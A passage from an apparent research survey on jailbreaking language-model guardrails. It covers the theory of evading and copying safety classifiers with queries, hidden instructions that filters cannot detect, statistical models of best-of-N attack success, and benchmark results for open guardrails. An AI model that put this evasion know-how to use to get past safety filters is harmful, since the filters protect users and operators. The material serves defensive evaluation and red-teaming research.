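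If the allowed region is the convex one, the diamond may touch it between corners, so checking the corners is not enough. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised search, which takes on the order of D⁵ queries for D features, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 features, that comes to 10¹⁵ queries, or $2.4 trillion at the image-filter price, so evasion can be unaffordable even when it provably takes only polynomially many queries.

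The way costs add up also matters. If the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal message, small changes spread over many features become relatively cheap. The region within a given cost is then a ball that bulges out between the corners, so flagged corners no longer rule out an evasion. For convex flagged regions, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method may need at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

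queries. With 20 features and a tolerance of 10%, that is about 7 million, whereas the diamond search, with the same starting range, needs at most 280. This lower bound offers defenders less protection than it seems to, because it applies only to attackers who insist on a nearly minimal cost. An attacker who would accept any usable disguise may find one much sooner.

### Copying a classifier and randomising it

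An attacker can also use queries to train a copy of the classifier, then search the copy for evasions without being flagged. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a copy from its decisions. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm, using the classifier's decisions as labels. The classifier itself fits these labels exactly, so the attacker's learning problem has a perfect solution even if the defender's had none.

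The theorem measures the copy's accuracy on the same mix of inputs that the attacker trained it on. A copy that agrees with a guardrail on 99.9% of ordinary traffic could still be wrong about most disguised harmful requests, because ordinary traffic contains few of them. The attacker would also need about as many labelled examples as a designer would need to train that kind of classifier, which could take a very large number of queries.

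One defence is to train two classifiers and choose between them at random for each input. Let p be the probability of using the first and Δ the share of inputs on which they disagree. The attacker's best copy then has an error rate of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

If the two classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the copy gets 5% of decisions wrong. This falls to 1% if the defender uses one of them 90% of the time.

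Vorobeychik and Li then work out how often the defender should use each classifier. Against a targeted attacker, who crafts one input to evade one of the two classifiers, the defender should use each half the time, even if one is less accurate. The attack always works when the system picks the classifier the attacker prepared for, and works with probability 1 − Δ when it picks the other. With Δ at 10%, the attacker still succeeds 95% of the time. Against indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with many inputs at once, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

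Randomisation is less useful when the classifiers are accurate, because two classifiers that are nearly always right rarely disagree. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they disagree on at most 4%, and the targeted attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li found a similar effect with pairs of spam filters trained on the Enron emails, where each filter used half of the features. Randomising made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the filters were trained on more data.

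The calculation covers a single attempt. If the system picks one of two classifiers at random for each query, an attacker whose request evades only one of them can resend the same text until it gets through, which takes two tries on average when both classifiers are equally likely to be picked. Randomisation makes the classifier harder to copy, but it loses a fixed input check's protection against identical repeats.

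### Lower bounds when the attacker knows the training method

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, look for classifiers that force any attacker to make many queries. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering inputs that moves each one no more than a set distance. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the classifier would allow, for at least 99% of possible training sets. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, set a stricter standard, requiring the attacker to find a successful alteration wherever one exists.

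Głuch and Urbanke's general bound comes from counting. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different plans. Suppose the best single plan works against only one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced. An attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time then needs at least 990,000 plans, and so at least 20 queries. The bound grows only logarithmically as the classifier becomes less predictable, so to raise it to 10,000 queries, the defender would have to reduce the best plan's chance of success to about one in 2^10,000.

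Some classifiers force an attacker to make many queries. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so probing one region reveals little about another. On a simple two-dimensional task, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed to attack this classifier grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier on the same task can be attacked with a small, fixed number of queries, because two binary searches locate two points on its boundary, and those points determine the whole line. For a simple neural network with an ellipsoid boundary, they argue that the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions, though part of the argument rests on conjectures.

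Głuch and Urbanke also show that accuracy can help the defender, which seems to contradict Vorobeychik and Li. The results differ because Głuch and Urbanke assume that, once the classifier has been trained, no input is much more likely than the others to be an error. A more accurate classifier therefore leaves the attacker fewer errors to find and no hint of where they are. The guarantee is still weak. If the classifier errs on one input in a million and an attacker with full knowledge could cause errors on half of all inputs, the bound is only about 17 queries, even under the most favourable version of the assumption.

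Głuch and Urbanke describe a way to add randomness to any accurate classifier while at most doubling its error rate. The resulting lower bound is proportional to

(distance between the classes) / (√d × size of the attacker's change),

where d is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, an attacker limited to a thousandth of the distance between the classes would need a number of queries on the order of 10. The bound tells a defender almost nothing when the attacker can make larger changes, as people who reword requests to a language model can.

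### Giving the attacker misleading answers

All these searches rely on truthful feedback. Wu and colleagues study a game in which attackers combine ways to disguise a request, and they consider a defender who deliberately gives false feedback. The system appears to accept a harmful request but returns a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker concludes that the disguise works and focuses on it, so the defender knows to focus on it too.

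In the ordinary version of the game, the attacker's success rate when both sides play optimally is

1 − (defender's budget / number of disguises) × (probability of the most common harmful goal).

Suppose there are 100 disguises and ten equally likely goals, and the defender can completely block five combinations of goal and disguise. The attacker succeeds 99.5% of the time, because the defender must spread that effort over all 1,000 combinations. If false feedback draws the attacker to one disguise for each goal, the defender can block five of the ten goals, and the attacker's success rate falls to 50%. If the defender can block ten combinations, it falls to zero. Inventing more disguises no longer helps the attacker.

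Wu and colleagues also tested the defence against their own attack, which tries each disguise with a few prompts and then concentrates on those that seem to work. The defence substantially reduced the attack's performance on every model they tested. It is well suited to countering this attack because the attack relies on early results.

The theorem assumes that the false answers deceive the attacker. Someone who asks for malicious code can run it and find that it does nothing, but someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may not discover the fault for weeks, if at all. Wu and colleagues note that a false answer could pass for a hallucination, a confident mistake common in language models. An honest user whose query the system wrongly suspects would also have trouble recognizing the deception, and might act on a useless answer. After a plain refusal, that user would at least know to look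 elsewhere.

### Requests that no outside filter can recognise

In the work described so far, the attacker searches for a weakness in a particular classifier. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, there are harmful requests that no fast filter can recognise, so an attacker who can write such requests doesn't need to search for a weakness.

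The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and spreading the work over many computers doesn't make solving it faster. Ball and colleagues construct a model that can recover a puzzle from the seemingly random word choices in an ordinary prompt, solve it and follow the instruction inside. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one.

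If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key, even a slower filter fails, as long as it runs in polynomial time. These versions of the argument need weaker cryptographic assumptions but require a model built to cooperate with attackers. Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. If a hidden watermark can survive a given kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive it too.

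They also prove that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. This result concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Instructions for a known weapon are probably closer to that case.

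Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems do not go that far. They prove that some models can defeat every such filter, but not that the models now in use can, and they admit that the behaviour of the model they construct may be contrived. They respond that weaknesses once dismissed as theoretical have later led to real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016.

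The gap in computing power between filter and model is realistic, however. Operators run a small check on every query because a full-sized one would be too expensive, and a capable model may correctly interpret a disguised request that the small check cannot. Sending suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier helps only if the first check flags them. Ball and colleagues' results do not rule out checks that read the main model's internal state while it works, since these can use the model's own interpretation of the request.

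### What carries over to text guardrails

Several assumptions behind the query counts don't hold for language. Lowd and Meek assume the attacker can set each feature separately, but someone rewording a request can't directly control its embedding. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge a similar obstacle for email. There is also no reason to expect a modern guardrail's flagged or allowed region to be convex. So neither the guarantee of success in polynomially many queries nor the matching lower bounds apply.

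The attacker's goal is different too. They need a useful answer as well as a "not flagged" result. But they don't need the disguise that changes their request least, so proofs that this disguise is hard to find give the operator little reassurance.

The theorems by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues also assume that the classifier never changes and that the attacker can query it freely. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against noisy classifiers or filters that designers frequently retrain. In practice, operators can update a guardrail during an attack and close the attacker's accounts. Nelson and colleagues add that a search starting from the attacker's ideal message makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. An attacker who starts from a harmless text and approaches the forbidden request gradually would be harder to spot, but might need more queries.

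An attacker can make progress with one bit of feedback per query and without reconstructing the classifier. This finding has held up best, and the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 attack on deployed classifiers supports it.

None of these theorems gives an operator a useful minimum number of queries for a particular neural guardrail. The proven minimums either are very small or apply to simpler classifiers and attackers who want a nearly optimal disguise. The operator of a deployed system has to estimate the number from repeated attacks.

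## Statistical models of success over many attempts

Making a thousand attempts on every request in a test set is slow and expensive, so testers usually make far fewer and estimate the results of further attempts. They need a model of how ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, grows with N. These models describe an attacker who makes many separate attempts and learns nothing from the results, unlike the attackers in the previous section, who use each response to choose the next query.

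### Equal and independent attempts

The simplest model gives every attempt on every request the same chance of success, p, and treats the attempts as independent. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues consider a case in which p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 1%. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. By the same formula, the chance reaches 95% after about 300 attempts.

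Real test sets mix easy and hard requests. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 1.9% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%, so that the average is still 1%. After 100 attempts, 85% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones have succeeded at least once, or 47% overall. If every request had a 1% chance per attempt, the overall figure would be 63%. After 1,000 attempts, nearly every easy request has succeeded, but more than a third of the hard ones have not. The overall figure is then 82%, compared with over 99.9% if all requests were equally hard.

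Any variation in difficulty among requests slows the curve like this. More attempts on an easy request add little, because it has probably succeeded already, and the requests that have not yet succeeded are the ones least likely to succeed on the next attempt. Mathematically, (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so its average over different values of p is higher than its value at the average p.

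### A power law from 2024

Best-of-N sampling is an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request and counts as a success if any copy gets a harmful answer. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question once, without alteration, the ASR was 0.6%. It rose to 41% with 100 altered copies and 78% with 10,000. Across the models they tested, the results roughly followed a power law:

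−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side shrinks towards zero as the ASR approaches 100%. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so a tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. A curve through those two points gives 75% at 6,000 attempts, close to the 74% that Hughes and colleagues report there.

They also tested how well the power law could forecast ASR. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs. The power law described the data but did not explain why the curve has this shape.

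### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar curve from differences in difficulty. In their model each request has its own chance of success per attempt, θ, and attempts on the same request are independent. Across requests, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at θ is proportional to

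θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The average of θ is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls the lower end of the distribution, and a smaller α means more requests have a chance very close to zero.

All N attempts on a request fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the Beta curve by this term only changes the power of (1 − θ), from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is another curve of the same family and its area has a known formula. Averaging over all requests gives

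1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a whole number n, Γ(n) is (n − 1)!. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α). The case α = 1 is the easiest to check, because the bracket is then exactly 1/(β + N), which is close to 1/N once N is much larger than β. For large N, therefore,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

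When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is nearly the same curve that Hughes and colleagues found, with b equal to α.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which makes the average chance of success per attempt about 9% and the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) about 1.69. The table compares the results with those for a test set in which every request has that same 9% chance.

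| Attempts per request | All requests equally hard | Beta model, exact | Beta model, large-N formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | – |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 73% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 96% |

The hard requests account for the difference. With these parameters, about 11% of requests succeed on more than a quarter of attempts, but 30% succeed on fewer than one attempt in 100, including 12% that succeed on fewer than one in 1,000. The large-N formula is inaccurate for small numbers of attempts and gives a negative rate at N = 1, so Feng and colleagues provide a correction for small N.

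Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests still unanswered by 10^(−α), or 0.40 in this example. A larger α therefore means faster progress for the attacker. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their own formulas show the opposite.)

A tester who has already measured the ASR at some smaller number of attempts, n, can remove β from the calculation. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for n attempts cancels the constant and leaves the anchored form:

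ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If the ASR at 100 attempts is 73%, the estimate at 1,000 is 1 − 0.27 × 0.40, or 89%. Solving for N gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target ASR. In this example, reaching 95% takes about 6,600 attempts per request and reaching 99% takes about 370,000, so most of the effort goes into the last few requests.

An attacker who will accept any harmful answer has a much easier task. If each attempt uses a randomly chosen request, the attacker does not get stuck on the hard ones, and every attempt has the average 9% chance of success. Twenty-five attempts then give a 91% chance of at least one success. An operator can use the same calculation to estimate how soon the first jailbreak will occur among harmful queries from many unconnected users. ASR@N instead measures how many of the specific requests on a list a persistent attacker would eventually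 get answered.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

To test the model, Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on two language models, the open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-mini, and scored the answers with two automated judges, for a total of 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench requests, which let them measure ASR@1000 directly. They then predicted ASR@1000 using only a random sample of 100 attempts per request.

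The baseline prediction treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it predicted that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. This is a poor estimate because a request that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 61% chance of showing no success in the first 100, yet would almost certainly succeed within 1,000. Feng and colleagues instead chose the α and β that made the whole set of success counts most likely, which allows for small chances that have not yet produced a success.

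The anchored Beta model's predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives the model's error as 1.25 points, but the 12 results in the main table average 1.66. The model's largest error was about six points, when it predicted 83% and the measured rate was 89%. Nine of its 12 predictions were too low, which is more dangerous for a defender than predictions that are too high.

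The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. In the other three, too many requests almost always or almost never succeeded for the distribution to fit. The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so the value measured for one combination does little to predict the value for another. Hughes and colleagues had found similar exponents across many models, but they used the same kind of attack throughout.

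The results suggest that a test can use a fairly small number of attempts per request. When Feng and colleagues divided about 8,000 attempts among 40, 80 or 159 requests, the average error stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 points. In simulations with 10,000 attempts and no limit on the number of requests, they estimated α most precisely with around ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Adding requests also brings more of the rare, very hard ones into the sample, and those determine the results at large N.

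The ranking of two attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted parameters give a first-attempt success rate of about 27% for an attack that uses a trained prompt generator and about 15% for one that randomly alters the text. The random alterations were ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained generator. The generator's first-attempt rate was high because it succeeded easily on some requests, but it made slow progress on the others.

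Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model, reversed when they changed the test settings. Under the original settings, an attack that rewrites requests could collect up to 25 answers per request, while one that uses fictional scenarios could collect only one, and the rewriting attack led by 32 points. With both limited to five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the answer limit may not explain the whole change. To address this problem, *Fair ASR* compares attacks under the same limit on calls to the target model, although equal numbers of calls can still require very different amounts of computation.

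### A drifting exponent

In the Beta model the exponent α stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that it rises. His model borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers, but for a single answer to each altered request it comes down to a different assumption about difficulty: the logarithm of a request's success chance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The chance itself is then log-normal. If E is minus the natural logarithm of that chance, then

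ASR@N ≈ 1 − average of exp(−N × e^(−E)), with E normally distributed.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Biroli estimates that E has a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8. A typical request therefore succeeds on about 1.2% of attempts. The rate falls to 0.2% for a request one standard deviation harder, and to less than 0.04% for a request two standard deviations harder.

The two models differ in how common extremely hard requests are. In a Beta distribution with α = 0.4, the share of requests whose chance of success is below some small value falls by a factor of 2.5 each time that value falls tenfold, however small it gets. In a log-normal distribution, that factor grows with each tenfold fall. Very hard requests therefore become scarce sooner, and each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger share of the remaining failures than the one before.

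Biroli measured this drift on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 400 requests from AdvBench. The best-fitting exponent was 0.33 around 30 attempts, 0.49 around 100, 0.74 around 1,000 and 0.89 around 3,000. With a stricter judge, the exponent was lower but still rose, from 0.13 to 0.65. If the exponent had stayed at 0.49, about a third of the requests still unanswered after 100 attempts would have remained unanswered after 1,000. The measured values imply that about a quarter did. A tester who assumes a fixed exponent will tend to underestimate the attacker's success, which would explain why most of the errors that Feng and colleagues found were underestimates.

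Biroli then fitted both statistical models to results from up to 100 altered copies of each request and predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta predictions. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The log-normal model's advantage also nearly disappeared in a test with 200 HarmBench requests when Biroli applied stricter definitions of success, because many of the requests never succeeded and every method predicted the failure rate well.

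Most of these experiments altered requests by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an outside attacker cannot do. A smaller experiment that changed the text itself supported the log-normal shape. Biroli did not test paraphrases or other rewordings that alter meaning, and these are closer to what a person attacking a guardrail would try.

### A crossover to exponential growth

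Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more abrupt change. When they sampled answers to harmful requests without an attack, the share of requests still unanswered fell as a power of N. When they added specially optimised text to the requests, the share on weaker models fell much faster:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. The last factor makes failures fall exponentially once N is larger than about 1/μ.

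They prove that μ depends on the requests most resistant to attack. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, μ is positive. With a minimum of 0.5% per attempt, for example, the exponential factor is 0.61 at 100 attempts and 0.007 at 1,000, so a forecast from the first 100 attempts could miss most of the later drop. Halder and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law. They infer that the pattern depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

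Biroli's alternative explanation is that the exponential drop comes from the hardest request in the test set. Once nearly all the others have succeeded, the rest of the curve describes that one request, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially because each attempt is equally likely to succeed. In his data, the drop began at about the point this explanation predicts, and it began later when he included more requests. He did not reanalyse the results of Halder and colleagues, so it is unclear which explanation holds for their models. Under either explanation, testers can learn little from a few hundred requests about how requests harder than any of those would behave.

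An unreliable judge can produce the same pattern. Biroli checked 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model by hand and weighted the sample to match the full set. He estimated that only 14% of the answers one automated judge marked as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, the first judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, a request that never truly succeeds has about a 76% chance of counting as a success within 100 attempts. Judge errors that hardly matter in a single-attempt test can therefore dominate ASR@N, a problem Nguyen and colleagues also warn about. Hughes and colleagues dealt with it by reading every answer their judge had flagged.

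The three models give similar predictions near the range of attempts a tester has data for, and diverge beyond it. Feng and colleagues showed that the Beta model can usually predict the results of ten times as many attempts to within a few points. A forecast for a hundred times as many depends much more on which model is right, and the evidence so far favours a rising exponent over a fixed one.

### Attacks that succeed every time

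When Hughes and colleagues reused an altered prompt that had worked once, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm propose counting an attack as successful only if it succeeds on all of k evaluations, which is a stricter measure than ASR@N.

If a request has a chance θ of success on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts succeed is θ^k. In the Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, at least one of ten attempts succeeds for 41% of requests, but all ten succeed for only about 0.02%. As k grows, the share of requests on which all k attempts succeed approaches the share on which the attack never fails.

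The experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues mostly measured how consistently an automated judge rated the same answers. They tested four attacks on five open models and had the judge evaluate the results repeatedly. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they set the judge to give its most likely verdict every time, the reduction disappeared. In one case, making the judge more random lowered the ASR over ten verdicts from 86% to 32%. The reduction therefore came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts on borderline answers, and it doesn't show how often the same prompt would work again. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper describes the evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

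How much consistency matters depends on how much each failed try costs. An attacker whose prompt works 20% of the time needs five tries on average for each answer, which is a minor inconvenience if tries are free. If each failure triggers a flag that costs $5, as in the earlier example, the four failures add $20 to the average cost of an answer. A prompt that works 90% of the time would add only about 56 cents. Someone who needs a long series of answers, such as the steps of a technical project, would also value a reliable prompt more than someone who needs a single answer.

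### What a guardrail changes

Most of this evidence concerns refusal training. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. Biroli attacked open models with no guardrail in front of them, as did Monteuuis and colleagues. One possible exception is Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan, which combined a safety-trained Llama 3 model with undisclosed defences. Hughes and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 67% on Cygnet after adjusting the instructions given to the model. The models tested were also small or are now old. Biroli's models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive current models to limit costs.

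A guardrail that uses a deterministic classifier breaks the assumption that every attempt has a fresh chance of success, because it gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same text. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so sending it the same request twice can produce a refusal and then an answer. The setting meant to remove this randomness does not always work. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeatedly sent harmless prompts to two commercial Claude models at that setting, 98.5% of the answers matched exactly on one model but only 58.5% on the other.

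Suppose each wording of a request has a 10% chance of passing a deterministic input check, and a wording that passes gets a harmful answer on 10% of attempts. A new wording then succeeds 1% of the time on its first try. An attacker with 100 queries could use them in different ways:

| Use of 100 queries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One wording, sent 100 times | 10% |
| Ten wordings, sent 10 times each | 49% |
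| 100 wordings, sent once each | 63% |

Biroli proves more generally that, in his model, new alterations are always at least as good for the attacker as repeats when the number of queries is fixed. A test that only resends the same text will therefore make an input check look stronger than it is. An output check offers less protection against repeats because the main model may write a different answer each time, so the check evaluates a new text.

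The example still treats the wordings as independent, but a classifier that flags one wording will probably flag others like it. So 100 slight variations may be equivalent to far fewer than 100 independent attempts. The models in this section also leave out adaptive attackers and operators who close accounts partway through an attack.

Some requests may never get through, whichever variation the attacker tries. Feng and colleagues extend their model to cover this case. If a share π of requests has no chance of success, then

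ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)),

and the curve levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. If a guardrail always blocks 30% of the requests and the rest follow the earlier example, the ASR is 63% at 1,000 attempts and can never exceed 70%. The ceiling applies only to the kind of attack in the test. A classifier that recognises every misspelled version of a request may still miss a paraphrase.

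A guardrail could also change the exponent. In an online discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers wrote that circuit breaking, a form of safety training, had changed it slightly, and that input and output classifiers would probably change it significantly. The team left testing the classifiers' effect for later work.

A defence that makes every small chance of success ten times smaller forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. Lowering the exponent can have a much larger effect. In the worked example, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, with β still at 4, reduces the first-attempt ASR only from 9% to 5%, but raises the number of attempts needed for an ASR of 95% from about 6,600 to about 12 million. A test with one attempt per request would make a defence that lowers α look only modestly useful.

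A tester may have trouble telling a true ceiling from a very small exponent. A request that succeeds on 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures do little to rule out lower success rates. Even 10,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.03%, and an attacker who can make several thousand queries may still find the attempt worthwhile at that rate.

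## Benchmark tests of guardrail classifiers

In most published tests of guardrails, the tester collects harmful and harmless prompts, submits each one once and compares the guardrail's classifications with the correct labels. Such a test takes few resources, and anyone can rerun it on a downloadable guardrail. However, the prompts are fixed, whereas a real attacker would change them in response to what the guardrail does.

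### How a benchmark scores a guardrail

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their benchmark in the usual way, taking harmful prompts from S-Eval, a collection that disguises requests with ten attack strategies, and harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The sample has 1,993 prompts, 57% of them harmful. Three large language models labelled each prompt, and the majority label counted as correct. People reviewed a label only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support it.

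A benchmark is easier when its harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources, because a guardrail can do fairly well just by recognising the style of an attack collection. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) avoided this in some of their tests of a Russian and English guardrail by matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a related topic, for example pairing illegal drugs with pharmacology.

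The tester then runs each guardrail, usually at its default threshold, and records its false positive rate and its miss rate, the share of harmful prompts that it passes. Many papers combine the results into one number. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The F1 score combines recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

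Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 73% on TRACE's prompts, higher than Llama Guard 4's 67%. On XSafety, another test set, Oblakov and colleagues found that three guardrails that flagged at least 97% of the harmless prompts had higher F1 scores than all 31 guardrails with more moderate false positive rates.

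*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its small input guardrail misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones, with a precision of 91.8%. On the hypothetical day of traffic described earlier, when harmful queries were rare, the same error rates would give a precision of 2%. Operators therefore need the false positive rate itself, but according to *Gate AI* (2026), published results for competing guardrails include it less often than any other common measure.

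### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Young took 800 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 500 harmless conversations from public collections, then wrote another 135 harmful and ten harmless prompts for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a request as corporate security testing or academic research, or put emotional pressure on the model. Young left out commercial guardrails because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing.

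Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%. A community version of Llama Guard came last with 38.0%. It passed 99.4% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones.

Accuracy was much lower on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

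Part of this loss comes from the mix of prompts, since 38% of the public prompts were harmless but only 7% of the new ones were. Most of these guardrails pass nearly all harmless prompts, so their accuracy falls when a test contains fewer of them. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, caught about 22% of harmful prompts and passed 97% of harmless ones. If those rates held for both sets, its accuracy would be 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, close to the 51.1% and 24.8% that Young measured.

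The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from Young's totals. The final column gives ranges because up to ten of the new prompts that each guardrail classified correctly could have been harmless.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% |
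| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

The three guardrails that did best on public prompts were much worse at catching harmful prompts in the new set, while Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B changed little. Young concludes that the size of the loss should be the main measure of a guardrail. That measure would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set, over Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which lost 37.9 points of accuracy. But Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B is the better choice of the two for an operator. It caught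 about as many of the new harmful prompts and far more of the public ones, and it made fewer mistakes on harmless prompts.

Young also found that two guardrails sometimes answered a prompt instead of judging it. This happened in 13.6% of outputs from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young calls this a new kind of jailbreak, because the guardrail itself may write harmful text. In most systems the user would never see that text, so the practical effect depends on what the system does when it receives no verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B explicitly passed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, but Young counts about half of its outputs on those prompts as errors. The other errors apparently contained no usable verdict. An operator who blocked every prompt without a usable verdict would miss far fewer harmful prompts, but would also block about a third of harmless ones.

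### Contamination, overfitting or harder prompts

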